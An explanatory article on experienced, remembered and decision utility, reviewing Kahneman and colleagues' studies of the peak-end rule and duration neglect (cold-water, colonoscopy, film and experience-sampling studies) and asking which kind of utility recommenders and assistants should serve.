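# Experienced, remembered and decision utility: which should an assistant or recommender serve?

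## What are experienced, remembered and decision utility?

In economics and psychology, utility measures how good an outcome is for a person. It can mean the pleasure or pain the outcome brings, or the weight the outcome carries when the person chooses. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) called the first "experienced utility" and the second "decision utility". They also named "remembered utility", a person's judgement of an episode once it is over, which turns out to differ from both.

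Recommenders (software that picks which video or song to show next) and AI assistants are both meant, at least in part, to benefit their users. But the option a person picks, the one she would enjoy most while it lasted and the one she would remember most fondly may all be different. Anyone who builds such software then has to decide which of the three it should aim for.

### From pleasure to choice

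Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, gave the older meaning of utility its standard form in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He defined utility as the property of an object by which it tends to produce pleasure or happiness, or to prevent pain. According to the history in McFadden (2013), *The New Science of Pleasure*, an experience's intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time determined its utility. Intensity and duration together already suggest a sum of feeling over time.

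Bentham needed only one word, "utility", because he thought that pleasure and pain determine both what people ought to do and what they will do. He and his followers did little measuring. They concluded from introspection that utility existed, and they treated choice as its automatic result. McFadden writes that their account of the pursuit of happiness "explained everything, and predicted nothing".

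A century later, in *Mathematical psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "psychophysical machine" that would continuously register the height of a person's pleasure. The machine, which he called a hedonimeter, would trace a curve on a moving surface. The area between the curve and the zero line over any period would be the quantity of happiness in that period. Colander (2007), in *Retrospectives*, reports that Edgeworth thought utility was directly measurable and looked to new developments in "physio-psychology" for a way to measure it.

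William Stanley Jevons, another founder of mathematical economics, had already taken a different approach in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871). He treated economics as "a Calculus of Pleasure and Pain" but doubted that anyone would ever measure feelings directly, so he used market behaviour as evidence of them. *Economic essays* quotes his proposal to estimate the comparative amounts of feelings from their effects on buying and selling, labouring and resting.

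Later economists still used choices as evidence but stopped studying the feelings behind them. Irving Fisher argued in 1892 that economists have no business building a theory of psychology. He considered the question of whether pleasure, duty or fear lay behind a desire to be two steps removed from the economic act of choice. Bruni and Sugden (2007) recount in *The road not taken* that neoclassical economics had rested on theoretical and experimental psychology before Vilfredo Pareto reformulated the theory of choice at the start of the twentieth century. Pareto argued for a science of rational choice that did not depend on psychology.

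John Hicks and Paul Samuelson then completed the new approach by the middle of the century. In the theory of revealed preference, an economist observes what a person buys at various prices and incomes and infers a ranking of goods that would explain the purchases. Utility is an index of that ranking. A higher number means that the person prefers the option, but the size of the gap between two numbers has no meaning.

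### The two arguments for looking only at choice

Kahneman and colleagues attribute this change to two standard arguments. The first is that nobody can observe or measure another person's feelings. The second is that nobody needs to, because rational people who want pleasant experiences will choose them, so their choices already show which experiences they find pleasant.

Kahneman and colleagues answer the claim that feelings can't be measured by pointing to psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to sensations. The loudness of a noise is as private as a pain, yet psychologists have measured it for decades by asking people to rate what they hear. The ratings rise with the physical intensity of the sound along a curve of similar shape for different people. Ratings of the pleasure of sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks also follow orderly curves.

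Feelings also have a natural zero. If someone puts one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a slightly warmer one, both hands will eventually have the same neutral sensation, neither hot nor cold. Kahneman and colleagues think that "neither pleasant nor unpleasant" works in the same way. Adding up feelings requires this zero point because it separates the moments that raise the sum from those that lower it.

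This is a good reply for one person's feelings over time. It is weaker for comparisons between people, because two people whose ratings rise along the same curve could still differ in how much a rating of seven hurts. Kahneman and colleagues hope that the neutral point will help there as well. An assistant with a single user can mostly ignore the problem of comparing people, because it only has to compare that user's moments with one another.

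The argument from choice is harder to refute. McFadden quotes an especially strong version that the economist Frank Taussig wrote in 1912. Taussig admitted that people buy foolish things, and things that eventually harm them, but he still took the consumer as the final judge. If a man gives something up to get an article, Taussig argued, the article has utility for him. That claim is true by definition, so we cannot infer from it whether the man enjoyed what he bought.

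Kahneman and colleagues illustrate the difference between decision utility and experienced utility with a thought experiment suggested by the economist Paul Romer. A patient with profound amnesia has two toasters. The right one works normally, but the left one gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast, and his gasp and the quick jerk of his hand show that it hurts. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't expect another and doesn't care which toaster he uses. The two toasters therefore have equal decision utility for him, even though using the left one gives him lower experienced utility.

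An economist could fairly object that the patient just lacks information, and would avoid the left-hand toaster if somebody warned him. That is true, but it greatly weakens the argument from choice, because a choice is evidence about an experience only so far as the chooser knows what the experience will be like. People with healthy memories get much of that knowledge from memory and guesswork. Whether their memories and guesses mislead them in practice is an empirical question that the toaster example can't settle. For that part of their case, Kahneman and colleagues rely on experiments in which ordinary people chose to repeat the more painful of two episodes.

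People can also choose something that gives them little pleasure without making a mistake. A father who gets up at three in the morning for a sick child gives the act great weight but takes little pleasure in it. Kahneman and colleagues allow for such cases by confining their analysis to situations where a separate value judgement has already made experience a relevant standard.

### Five utilities on one holiday

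Kahneman and colleagues define several narrower terms besides experienced and decision utility. An invented example shows how they fit together. Marta is choosing between a week in Lisbon and a week in a lakeside cottage at the same price. Her feelings are scored from −10 (awful) to +10 (blissful), with 0 as neutral.

| Term | Meaning | Marta's holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted utility | A person's belief, before an experience, about how it will feel | In March she expects the week in Lisbon to be delightful |
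| Decision utility | The weight an option has in a person's choices | She books Lisbon, and would have done so even at €200 more than the cottage |
| Instant utility | How good or bad a single moment feels to the person living it | −3 in the airport queue, +8 at dinner on the last night |
| Total utility | The instant utility of an episode added up over its whole duration | 172 points over the week |
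| Remembered utility | A person's overall judgement, after an episode, of how good or bad it felt | In June she tells a friend that the week was wonderful |

Total utility is the odd one out, because nobody feels it or reports it. It is what an episode amounts to under a rule for adding up moments. In the simplest version the rule is Edgeworth's area under the curve:

total utility = ∫ u(t) dt

Here u(t) is instant utility at time t, and the integral runs from the start of the episode to its end. Say Marta is awake for 98 hours of her week. She spends 80 of them in mild contentment at +2, 12 in queues and transit at −3, and 6 in delight at +8. The sum is 160 − 36 + 48, or 172. Adding the hours this way means counting an hour at +8 as worth four hours at +2, which is a strong assumption. Kahneman and colleagues set out formal conditions under which such a sum makes sense.

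A second week of nothing but mild contentment would add 196 points and more than double the total, but it might barely change what Marta tells her friend. Kahneman and colleagues report that people's retrospective judgements follow the most intense moment and the last one (the peak-end rule) and give almost no weight to how long an episode lasted.

The boundaries of an episode are partly a matter of judgement. Kahneman and colleagues give a safari in Kenya, together with the later evenings of slides and stories, as an example of an outcome that extends over time. If Marta enjoys looking through her photographs in November, that enjoyment is instant utility, and it counts towards the holiday's total if the episode includes its aftermath. It differs from remembered utility, which is her verdict on how the week felt and could be very favourable even if she never thought of Lisbon again after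 giving it.

Kahneman and colleagues use "experienced utility" broadly, to cover both reports made during an experience and reports made afterward. Many discussions, however, contrast experienced utility with remembered utility, which is part of experienced utility in the broad sense. The term is clearer when it means only the quality of an experience as the person lives it.

### How researchers measure each one

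The most direct way to measure instant utility is to have people report it during an experience. Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman had people move a sliding knob to show how they felt from second to second as they watched short film clips, some pleasant (a coral reef) and some unpleasant (an amputation). Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman asked hospital patients to rate their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Constant rating could change the experience, though Kahneman and colleagues cite three studies in which it had little or no effect on how people judged the episode afterwards.

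Sometimes someone else can rate the experience. For 53 of the colonoscopy patients, an observer in the room estimated their discomfort each minute, and the patients reported nothing until later. The average of the observer's peak and final estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later judgements. That is a high correlation for someone who was only watching, but pain during a medical procedure is probably easier to see than boredom in front of a screen.

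People can't rate their feelings with a knob all day, so researchers study ordinary life with experience sampling, in which a beeper or similar device goes off at intervals and the person records what she is doing and how she feels. This method records feelings before memory reshapes them, but it interrupts people often.

The day reconstruction method, introduced in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004), is a cheaper substitute for experience sampling. Participants systematically record what they did the previous day and how each activity felt, following procedures designed to limit recall errors. In a sample of 909 employed women, the results closely matched established findings from experience sampling. The method still relies on memory, but because participants recall particular activities from the day before, a single overall impression is less likely to colour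 all their answers. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* reviews both methods alongside ordinary satisfaction questions and concludes that their measurement properties are generally quite good, though some questions remain about how people arrive at their answers.

Remembered utility is the easiest to collect, since it takes only a question afterwards. The colonoscopy patients rated the "total amount of pain experienced" on a ten-point scale. They also ranked the procedure among other unpleasant events, such as stubbing a toe or an average visit to the dentist. The pain question was worded as a measure of total utility, but the patients' answers were remembered judgements that largely ignored duration. As a partial fix, Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking separately how long the episode lasted and how it felt on average, then combining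 the two answers.

Researchers measure predicted utility by asking people to forecast how much they will like something. Kahneman and Jackie Snell had people predict how their taste for ice cream, yogurt or a piece of music would change over a week of repeated exposure, then compared the forecasts with what happened.

Researchers infer decision utility from choices, either directly, when a person picks one of two similar options, or indirectly, from the most she would pay. Surveys of willingness to pay depend heavily on forecasts. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) argue that these forecasts contain systematic errors, because people underestimate how far they will adapt to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. They consider day reconstruction as a possible alternative for economic appraisal.

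### What clicks, ratings and later verdicts are evidence of

A deployed system can rarely measure experience as it happens, with a rating knob or a beeper. It has records of behaviour and occasional answers to questions. When Marta clicks on a video, she has seen only its title and a picture, so the click is evidence of decision utility and, indirectly, of the experience she predicted. Viewing time is closer to the experience, but it is still a record of her repeated choices not to stop.

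If she gives the video four stars afterwards, the rating is evidence of remembered utility, provided she was rating how much she enjoyed it. She may instead have been rating the quality of the film-making or asking for more videos like it. A return visit is just as ambiguous. As a choice, it is evidence of decision utility, but Kahneman and colleagues also infer remembered utility from what people later approach or avoid. That inference assumes that memory drives the choice, so it fails when habit drives it instead.

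Suppose Marta asks an assistant whether to confront her landlord, follows the advice, and says two months later that it was good advice. Her answer is a hindsight judgement, an evaluation based on how things turned out. It can be very positive even about a conversation she hated at the time.

Instant utility is the hardest of the five to recover from such records. A log of the amnesiac's kitchen would show that he used the two toasters equally, and he would report no complaints in a survey the next morning. The evidence that one toaster hurt him was his gasp, which would not appear in the log or the survey.

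## How does memory turn an episode into a single verdict?

Unlike the amnesiac with the two toasters, who remembers nothing of his shock, most people come away from an unpleasant experience with an overall judgement of it, which they rely on when deciding whether to go through it again. In the early 1990s Kahneman and several collaborators tested how well such judgements match the feelings behind them. They had people report how they felt from moment to moment and then asked for an overall verdict afterwards.

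### Adding moments up or averaging a few of them

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, contrast two ways of getting from many moments to one verdict. A person could add the moments up, which gives total utility. Or she could take a weighted average:

verdict = w₁u(t₁) + w₂u(t₂) + … , where w₁ + w₂ + … = 1

The weights in an average must sum to one however long the episode lasts, so an average doesn't grow with duration as a sum does. The peak-end rule gives a weight of one half each to the most intense moment and the last moment, and zero to all the others.

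If an episode is scored by summing its moments, an extra painful moment makes it worse and an extra pleasant one makes it better. This property is called temporal monotonicity, and an average can violate it. In a 1992 study by Varey and Kahneman, people read discomfort ratings that a stranger had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience, such as listening to a loud drill. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 less bad than 2-5-8, although it has five more minutes of discomfort. The longer series has a higher sum (19 versus 15) but a lower average of its peak and final ratings (6 versus 8).

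Peak and end together accounted for 94 percent of the variation in people's judgements in that study, and duration explained only 3 percent more. But these people were reading short rows of numbers about somebody else, and they might judge their own pain quite differently.

### Long films and long medical procedures

Fredrickson and Kahneman showed 32 students a series of film clips. Among them were six pleasant and six unpleasant clips that came in two lengths, a short version of about half a minute and a long one about three times that. The clips had no plot, so the longer versions mostly showed more of the same. Each student saw only one version of each clip, reported her feelings continuously with a sliding knob, and then marked on a line how much pleasure or discomfort she had felt overall.

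The table gives the average correlations between these overall ratings and various features of the clips.

| Predictor of the overall rating | Pleasant clips | Unpleasant clips |
|---|---|---|
| Peak feeling | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Final feeling | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Peak and final feeling combined | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Duration | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Duration, with peak and final feeling held constant | 0.06 | −0.02 |

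The long unpleasant clips got worse ratings than the short ones, 65 against 55 out of 100, because they had worse peaks and worse endings. Students' live ratings showed that they felt worse the longer they watched. Once Fredrickson and Kahneman accounted for the peaks and endings, duration made no further difference.

These results are better evidence for duration neglect than for the importance of endings. For the unpleasant clips, the peak alone predicted the ratings better than peak and end combined. Peak and end were also so closely correlated (0.91) that their effects are hard to separate with these clips. Each student's correlations are based on only six clips, although averaging over 32 students partly makes up for this.

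The ratings of two of the pleasant clips seem to violate temporal monotonicity. Students rated the long version of waves breaking on a beach at 45 and the short version at 51, although on average they were still enjoying the waves when the long version ended. The long version of a puppy playing with a flower also scored slightly lower than the short one. With only 16 viewers per version, these differences could be due to chance, but if students had added up the pleasant moments, the long versions should have scored higher.

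Constant rating could have distracted the students from the passage of time. In a second experiment, 96 other students watched the clips without rating them live and later ranked them for use in a future videotape. For the unpleasant clips, duration correlated at 0.24 with the rankings of students who knew about the ranking task in advance, and at 0.12 with those of students who didn't. Duration mattered little in either group, and may have mattered less when people had to judge from memory.

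A film clip is a mild experience, and the experimenters chose its length. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, studied colonoscopies, which hurt much more and vary in length for medical reasons. The procedures lasted from 4 minutes to more than an hour and averaged 23 minutes.

Kahneman and colleagues report in *Back to Bentham?* that the average of patients' peak and final pain ratings correlated at 0.67 with their later judgements of the whole procedure, while its duration correlated at 0.03. Squaring these figures shows that the peak-end average accounts for about 45 percent of the variation in those judgements, and duration for about a tenth of one percent.

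The doctors showed the same pattern, though they had not felt the pain. Their answers about whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic correlated at only 0.05 with the length of the procedure.

In *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (2000), which they wrote with Kahneman, Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein dispute his conclusions. They object that drugs may have blurred the patients' sense of time, since only 17 percent had received none. Kahneman answers that the average patient's worst pain still reached 7.7 out of 10, and that being asked for a rating every minute reminded patients of the time. He adds that the few patients without anaesthesia showed no effect of duration either. His reply is reasonable, though it relies on evidence from so few patients.

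### Choosing the longer pain

These studies concern judgements, and a person could misjudge an episode but still choose well. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested whether people would choose more pain over less.

Thirty-two male students held one hand in moderately painful 14°C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds and then kept it there for another 30 seconds while hidden pumps gradually warmed the water by about one degree, which is still unpleasant but, for most people, clearly less so. Some students had the short trial first and others the long one. They rated their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. Then the experimenter told them they could choose which trial to repeat.

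The long trial contains all the pain of the short one plus another half minute of pain, so nobody trying to minimise pain should choose it. Yet 22 of the 32 students (69 percent) chose it.

Their choices depended on whether they had felt the improvement at the end. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by two points or more, 17 chose the long trial. Their average discomfort was 8.5 at 60 seconds and 4.4 at 90 seconds. If 8.5 was also their worst moment in both trials, the comparison looks like this:

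| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Worst moment | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Last moment | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Peak-end average | 8.5 | (8.5 + 4.4) / 2 = 6.45 |
| Total pain (points × seconds) | at most 8.5 × 60 = 510 | the same, plus about 6.45 × 30 ≈ 194 |

The figure of 194 is based on the assumption that discomfort fell steadily over the last half minute. The figure of 510 is an upper limit, calculated as if every second of the first minute had been as bad as the worst. On these assumptions, the long trial involved at least 38 percent more total pain, but its peak-end average was 24 percent lower.

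The other 11 students barely noticed the warming. Their worst and last moments were about equally bad in both trials, so the peak-end rule predicts an even split. Five chose the long trial and six the short one. If they had been minimising total pain, all 11 would have chosen the short one.

The students' behaviour rules out some other explanations. They weren't trying to prove how tough they were, since they all pulled their hands out as soon as they were allowed to. Nor were they choosing the long trial for the relief afterwards, since the relief was stronger after the short trial. Another 37 people did the experiment without reporting their discomfort as they went along, and 24 of them chose the long trial. Across both groups, 46 of 69 people, or two thirds, made this mistake.

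Kahneman and colleagues doubt that anyone would have stayed in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. They didn't test this, but it's hard to disagree. It suggests that the students didn't like the extra half minute itself and chose based on how they remembered the two trials.

Charles Schreiber and Kahneman got a similar result with unpleasant sounds. People heard ten seconds of noise at 78 decibels, and also the same noise followed by four more seconds at a noticeably quieter 66 decibels. When they had to choose one to hear again, they tended to pick the longer one. The two sounds were played in immediate succession, so people probably hadn't just forgotten the shorter one. The pattern didn't change with practice over a series of ten decisions, five of which were between a long sound and a short one.

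The choices don't prove that people gave no weight to duration. If a student thinks an extra 30 seconds makes a trial one point worse, but the better ending improves his peak-end average by two points, he still prefers the long trial. Ariely and colleagues, including Kahneman, agree. The evidence for almost complete neglect comes from the films and the hospital patients.

### A gentler ending in the clinic

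The hospital results were only correlations, so Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman changed the endings of real colonoscopies. *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003) reports their randomised trial with 682 outpatients in Toronto. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. This is uncomfortable, but usually milder than what comes before. The doctor opened the envelope with the patient's assignment only at the final stage, and nobody told the patients which group they were in.

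| | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it the worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The gentler ending improved patients' memories of the procedure by about a tenth. The effect was modest, but so was the extension, which added less than a minute on average. Patients in the extended group also reported slightly less pain in the earlier stages. Those differences weren't statistically significant, but they may have contributed a little to the better memories.

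The effect on behaviour is less certain. Over a median of 5.3 years, the difference in return rates, 48 versus 53 percent, could have been chance. It became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for whether patients had had a colonoscopy before, why they were having this one and whether it found anything abnormal. The adjusted odds of returning were 41 percent higher in the extended group, with a confidence interval from 2 to 96 percent. Some adjustment makes sense, because more patients in the usual-care group had had a previous colonoscopy, and such patients tend to come back anyway. But the researchers chose these three factors because they predicted return in the same data, so the result needs more caution than a planned comparison would.

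Remembered discomfort predicted who came back. Of the patients who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of the eight experiences, 45 percent returned, compared with 64 percent of those who ranked it the least bad. None of the measures of pain during the procedure significantly predicted return. This fits the idea that people decide by what they remember, although the patients who remembered the procedure as worse may also have differed in other ways.

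The trial also supports duration neglect. The length of the procedure correlated at only 0.10 with remembered discomfort, and at 0.01 among the roughly 75 patients who had received no anaesthetic. With that many unsedated patients, sedation is a less likely explanation for the weak correlation than it was in the earlier study.

The trial supports the peak-end rule much less. A patient's average pain over the whole procedure correlated with remembered discomfort at 0.56, compared with 0.44 for the worst pain and 0.33 for the final pain. Redelmeier and colleagues don't report a correlation for the average of peak and final pain. But if the two varied about equally and were uncorrelated, their average would reach only about 0.54, and less if patients with high peaks also tended to have painful endings. A plain average of all the moments therefore did at least as well as the peak-end average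 in this trial. It also predicts that adding a mild minute will improve the memory, because the extra minute lowers the average pain.

### One moment standing in for the whole

Kahneman and his collaborators explain this with the idea of a representative moment. In their account, people judge a past episode by their emotional response to an impression of what it was like at a typical or striking moment, rather than by replaying it and adding up the feelings. They compare the representative moment to a collage because it draws on several points in the episode, including the peak and the end.

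Fredrickson and Kahneman borrow an image from the novelist Milan Kundera, who wrote that "memory does not make films, it makes photographs". A film has a running time, but a handful of photographs from a two-week holiday may look just like those from a one-week holiday.

Similarly, rats that have received repeated electric shocks show more fear if the shocks were stronger, but not if they were longer. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that animals had no particular need to evolve an accurate record of total pain. They need to know which situations to avoid, and the intensity of the pain may be a good enough guide.

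Which moments shape the remembered verdict seems to depend on what they mean to the person. In an experiment by Fredrickson, pairs of new acquaintances talked over several sessions. Among people who believed the last conversation ended their contact, feelings during it closely matched their judgement of the whole relationship. There was no such match among those who expected to meet again. So the last moment counts when people see it as an ending, not just because it is fresh in memory.

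The peak can also have no effect on the overall judgement. Ziv Carmon and Kahneman had people wait in simulated queues. Joining an unusually short queue made people hopeful, and they stayed hopeful for quite a while even when it moved slowly. Once they gave up hope of a short wait, their mood turned sharply negative, and their overall judgements reflected only that disappointment.

The representative moment is a looser idea than the peak-end rule, so it is harder to refute. It fits the data if peak and end predict the verdict, because the representative moment can include them, and it also fits if average pain predicts the verdict better, as in the Toronto trial, because the representative moment can be a typical one. The idea does rule out a verdict that grows in proportion to duration, and none of these experiments found one.

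The film, colonoscopy, cold-water and sound experiments all used short episodes in which people were passive and felt either good or bad, not both. A holiday or an evening online isn't like that, and later studies have tested the peak-end rule on more ordinary experiences.

### Why knowing the durations doesn't help

The students in the cold-water experiment could have worked out that the long trial was worse. On average they judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, but only 17 of the 32 students got it right. Nine reported no difference, and six thought the long trial was the shorter one.

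The participants' knowledge of the durations had little to do with their choices. Their choice of trial correlated at 0.80 with which one they remembered as less uncomfortable, but only at 0.16 with which one they thought was longer. After comparing the durations, one student muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

Kahneman and colleagues call this a failure of attention. The students had the information about duration but didn't use it. When asked which trial to repeat, they could compare two remembered feelings, one less unpleasant than the other. To see the mistake, they would have had to set those feelings aside, compare the trials second by second, and notice that the first 60 seconds were the same, but the question didn't prompt them to do so.

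Side-by-side descriptions make the two trials easier to compare. In unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues mention in *Back to Bentham?*, people who had to choose between written profiles of a long and a short trial almost always chose the short one. Most people who rated such profiles one at a time followed the peak-end rule and so rated the long trial better.

People who neglect duration don't necessarily think it unimportant. They can easily weigh five days in a first-class cabin against two weeks in tourist class, because the durations are part of the description. People also remember some experiences, such as a commute or a long labour, partly for their length.

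Ariely and Loewenstein go further and argue that it is usually sensible to leave duration out of the verdict. If Marta remembers that the dentist's drill was very painful and that it lasted ten minutes, she can estimate what twenty minutes would be like. If she had stored only a total, she would first have to work out how much of it was due to how long the drilling lasted. They also think some people in these experiments answered a different question from the one the researchers had in mind. When a friend asks how painful your colonoscopy was, you would normally describe the worst part rather than multiply the pain by the number of minutes.

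That is a good defence of storing the two separately, but separate storage only helps if people combine them when they choose. The cold-water students mostly didn't, and because they were choosing a trial to go through, a misunderstanding about how to rate pain can't explain their choices.

The remaining disagreement is about how often neglecting duration matters. Ariely and Loewenstein argue that it leads to bad choices only when people don't know how long the next experience will last, can't control its length, and would be right to expect it to last about as long as the previous one. They think this combination is very rare. Kahneman replies that people normally judge experiences one at a time, with no second experience to draw their attention to length, so he expects them to ignore duration in many everyday choices.

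An evening with a video recommender meets some of these conditions. Marta may not know how long she will watch, and last night's three hours may be a fair guide to tonight's. But she can close the app whenever she likes, while the students with their hands in cold water felt they couldn't stop. How far their mistake applies to her depends on how freely she stops in practice.

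## How well does the peak-end rule hold in everyday life?

Psychologists have tested the peak-end rule beyond films, colonoscopies and cold water, on holidays, music, childbirth and ordinary working weeks. A meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 results. Feelings at the peak and end correlated with people's later judgements at 0.58 (95 percent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), so they account for about a third of the variation in those judgements. The length of the experience had essentially no effect.

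Peak and end also predicted the judgements better than the first moment, the least intense moment, or whether feelings improved or worsened. But the plain average of all the moments predicted them about as well.

### When the average and the peak-end rule agree

That last result changes what the peak-end rule means in practice. If the peak and the end usually resemble the rest of an experience, the option people remember as better will usually also be the one that felt better on average. A good memory would be weak evidence of how the experience had felt if people remembered only those two moments and they had little to do with the rest.

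Cojuharenco and Ryvkin, in *Peak-End rule versus average utility*, worked out when the peak-end rule and the average rank experiences alike, and used earlier data to estimate how often this happens. They identify two conditions for agreement. The first is that people differ in how they perceive the same stimulus. Someone very sensitive to pain will have a worse peak, end and average than someone less sensitive, so all three measures rank the two people in the same order. The second is that impressions persist. If a person who feels bad at one moment usually still feels bad at the next, any two moments are a fair sample of the whole experience. Cojuharenco and Ryvkin found that peak-end and average scores are strongly associated in real data as well as in theory.

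Three invented evenings show how persistence works. Marta scores each of four hours from −10 to +10.

| Evening | Hour by hour | Average | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner with a friend | 5, 6, 6, 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Television at home | 3, 3, 4, 3 | 3.25 | 3.5 |
| A concert after a long queue | −1, 0, 9, 8 | 4 | 8.5 |

Her feelings hardly change during the dinner or the television, and the dinner scores higher under both the peak-end rule and the average. The concert evening has two poor hours and two superb ones, so it scores far above the dinner under the peak-end rule but well below it on the average.

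The first condition does little to help an assistant that serves only Marta, since it compares her evenings with one another and not with other people's. It has to rely on persistence. Even if the two rules agreed perfectly, both would still ignore duration. The evenings in the table all last four hours, so the average and the total rank them identically, but they might rank options of different lengths differently.

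### Four weeks of reports

Because peak, end and average are closely related, a good test has to check whether the peak and end help predict people's overall judgements once the average is known. Many earlier field studies didn't do this, or had fewer than 80 participants. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, did it with four experience-sampling samples from Germany and Poland, totalling 1,889 people and 131,575 reports. For four weeks, participants rated how happy they felt on a six-point scale in short surveys four or five times a day. Afterwards they judged how happy they had been overall.

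Scharbert and colleagues worded the final question in three ways. Everyone rated the statement "In general, I feel happy". In three of the samples, people also answered one of two more specific questions, chosen at random. Some rated how happy they had felt over the past four weeks. Others were reminded of the surveys and asked what their average answer had been.

The table shows how strongly each measure predicted the final judgement with the other two held constant. A value of 0.13 for the best moment means that a difference of one standard deviation (a typical amount of spread between people) in that measure goes with a difference of 0.13 standard deviations in the judgement.

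| Final question | Average of all reports | Best moment | Last moment | Variation explained by the average alone | With best and last moments added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy in general | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 45.7% | 48.1% |
| Happy over the past four weeks | 0.47 | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.10 | 34.2% | 34.9% |
| Own average answer | 0.67 | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) | 54.9% | 55.1% |

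Peaks and ends had a small influence that depended on the question. It was clearest when people were asked about their happiness in general, which isn't strictly a question about the four weeks. Someone who gives extra weight to last week in answering may be reasoning sensibly, since recent weeks are better evidence of how things are going now, and Scharbert and colleagues make a similar point. When the question was about the past four weeks, the effect of the last moment was barely significant, and adding the best and last moments together did not significantly improve the prediction. When people estimated their own average answer, both effects disappeared.

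Scharbert and colleagues also repeated the analysis with the best and last day, and then the best and last week. Ten of the 18 effects they tested were significant, and effects tended to be larger for longer periods. For instance, the best week had an effect of 0.21 on people's estimates of their average answer. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a week supplies about a quarter of the reports in the monthly average, so its effect is harder to separate from that of the average itself.

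These results don't show that memory was accurate. The average report correlated at 0.58 with judgements of the past four weeks and at 0.74 with people's estimates of their average answer. If both measures follow a bell curve, the chance that they put two randomly chosen people in the same order is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. That gives about 70 percent for the first question and 77 percent for the second, when guessing would give 50. So there was plenty of disagreement between experience and memory, but the best and last moments explained very little of it. Ordinary forgetting and the roughness of a single six-point question are likelier causes.

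People also remembered being happier than their reports showed, by about a third of a standard deviation, and more anxious and stressed. They exaggerated their anxiety by 1.2 standard deviations when asked about the past four weeks, and by about half that when estimating their average answer. An exaggeration that everyone shares wouldn't change which of two options scores higher, but it would mislead anyone who used the later score to measure the original feeling.

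### Good and bad feelings leave different memories

A week usually contains both pleasant and unpleasant feelings, so its peak could be either the best day or the worst day. In 2019 Yoav Ganzach and Einat Yaor therefore studied the two kinds of feeling separately. In their larger study, 1,812 American adults reported by telephone on seven consecutive evenings how much of the time they had felt each of 27 emotions. On the last evening they also answered the same questions about the whole week. The table again gives the effect of each measure with the others held constant.

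| Predictor of the weekly judgement | Positive feelings | Negative feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Average day | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Most intense day | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Last day | 0.22 | −0.01 |

People's memory of how bad the week had been reflected its worst day (the peak), while their memory of how good it had been reflected its last day (the end). Ganzach and Yaor think this happens because bad experiences are easier to remember. On Sunday, people can still recall a terrible Tuesday, but pleasant days are harder to tell apart, so they judge how good the week was by how Sunday felt.

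The last day may have had an effect simply because people described it and the whole week in the same interview, and a good mood that evening could have made both answers more positive. A similar study by Ganzach and Yaor of 222 people, mostly students, showed the same pattern, but the differences between positive and negative feelings were not statistically significant.

Memory also exaggerated negative feelings more than positive ones. On a scale from 0 to 4, the American adults' negative feelings averaged 0.19 in the daily interviews and 0.36 in the weekly one, nearly twice as high. Their positive feelings rose only from 2.74 to 2.77. A single star rating can't show this difference because it combines good and bad feelings into one number.

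Most of these results compare one person with another, which is the wrong comparison for an assistant choosing among options for a single user. The smaller study also compared each person's days with one another, using feelings they reported at up to eight random times a day. If a day's average negative feeling was one point higher on a five-point scale, the person judged the day 0.78 points worse that evening. If only the worst moment was one point worse, the person judged the day 0.17 points worse. The last moment had no significant effect. At least for ordinary days, people's judgments mostly followed how the day had felt on average.

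Talya Miron-Shatz had already found something similar using day reconstruction in three national samples. According to the summary in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, people's average feeling, weighted by how long each activity lasted, best predicted how they judged the day, and they largely ignored how it ended. Most people end the day by getting ready for bed, which few would consider a meaningful ending.

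### Holidays, films and small gifts

Kemp, Burt and Furneaux found little support for the peak-end rule when they tested it in 2008 on students who took a week's holiday, although holidays seem to suit the rule because they have highlights and a definite last day. Geng and colleagues reported in 2013 that peaks and ends predicted how people judged a holiday the day after it ended and three weeks later, but not after seven weeks. Scharbert and colleagues point out that Geng's team did not control for how good the holiday was on average, so the holidays with the best peaks may just have been better overall. The fading is still plausible, because as time passes people rely less on remembered details and more on their general knowledge of what such a trip is like.

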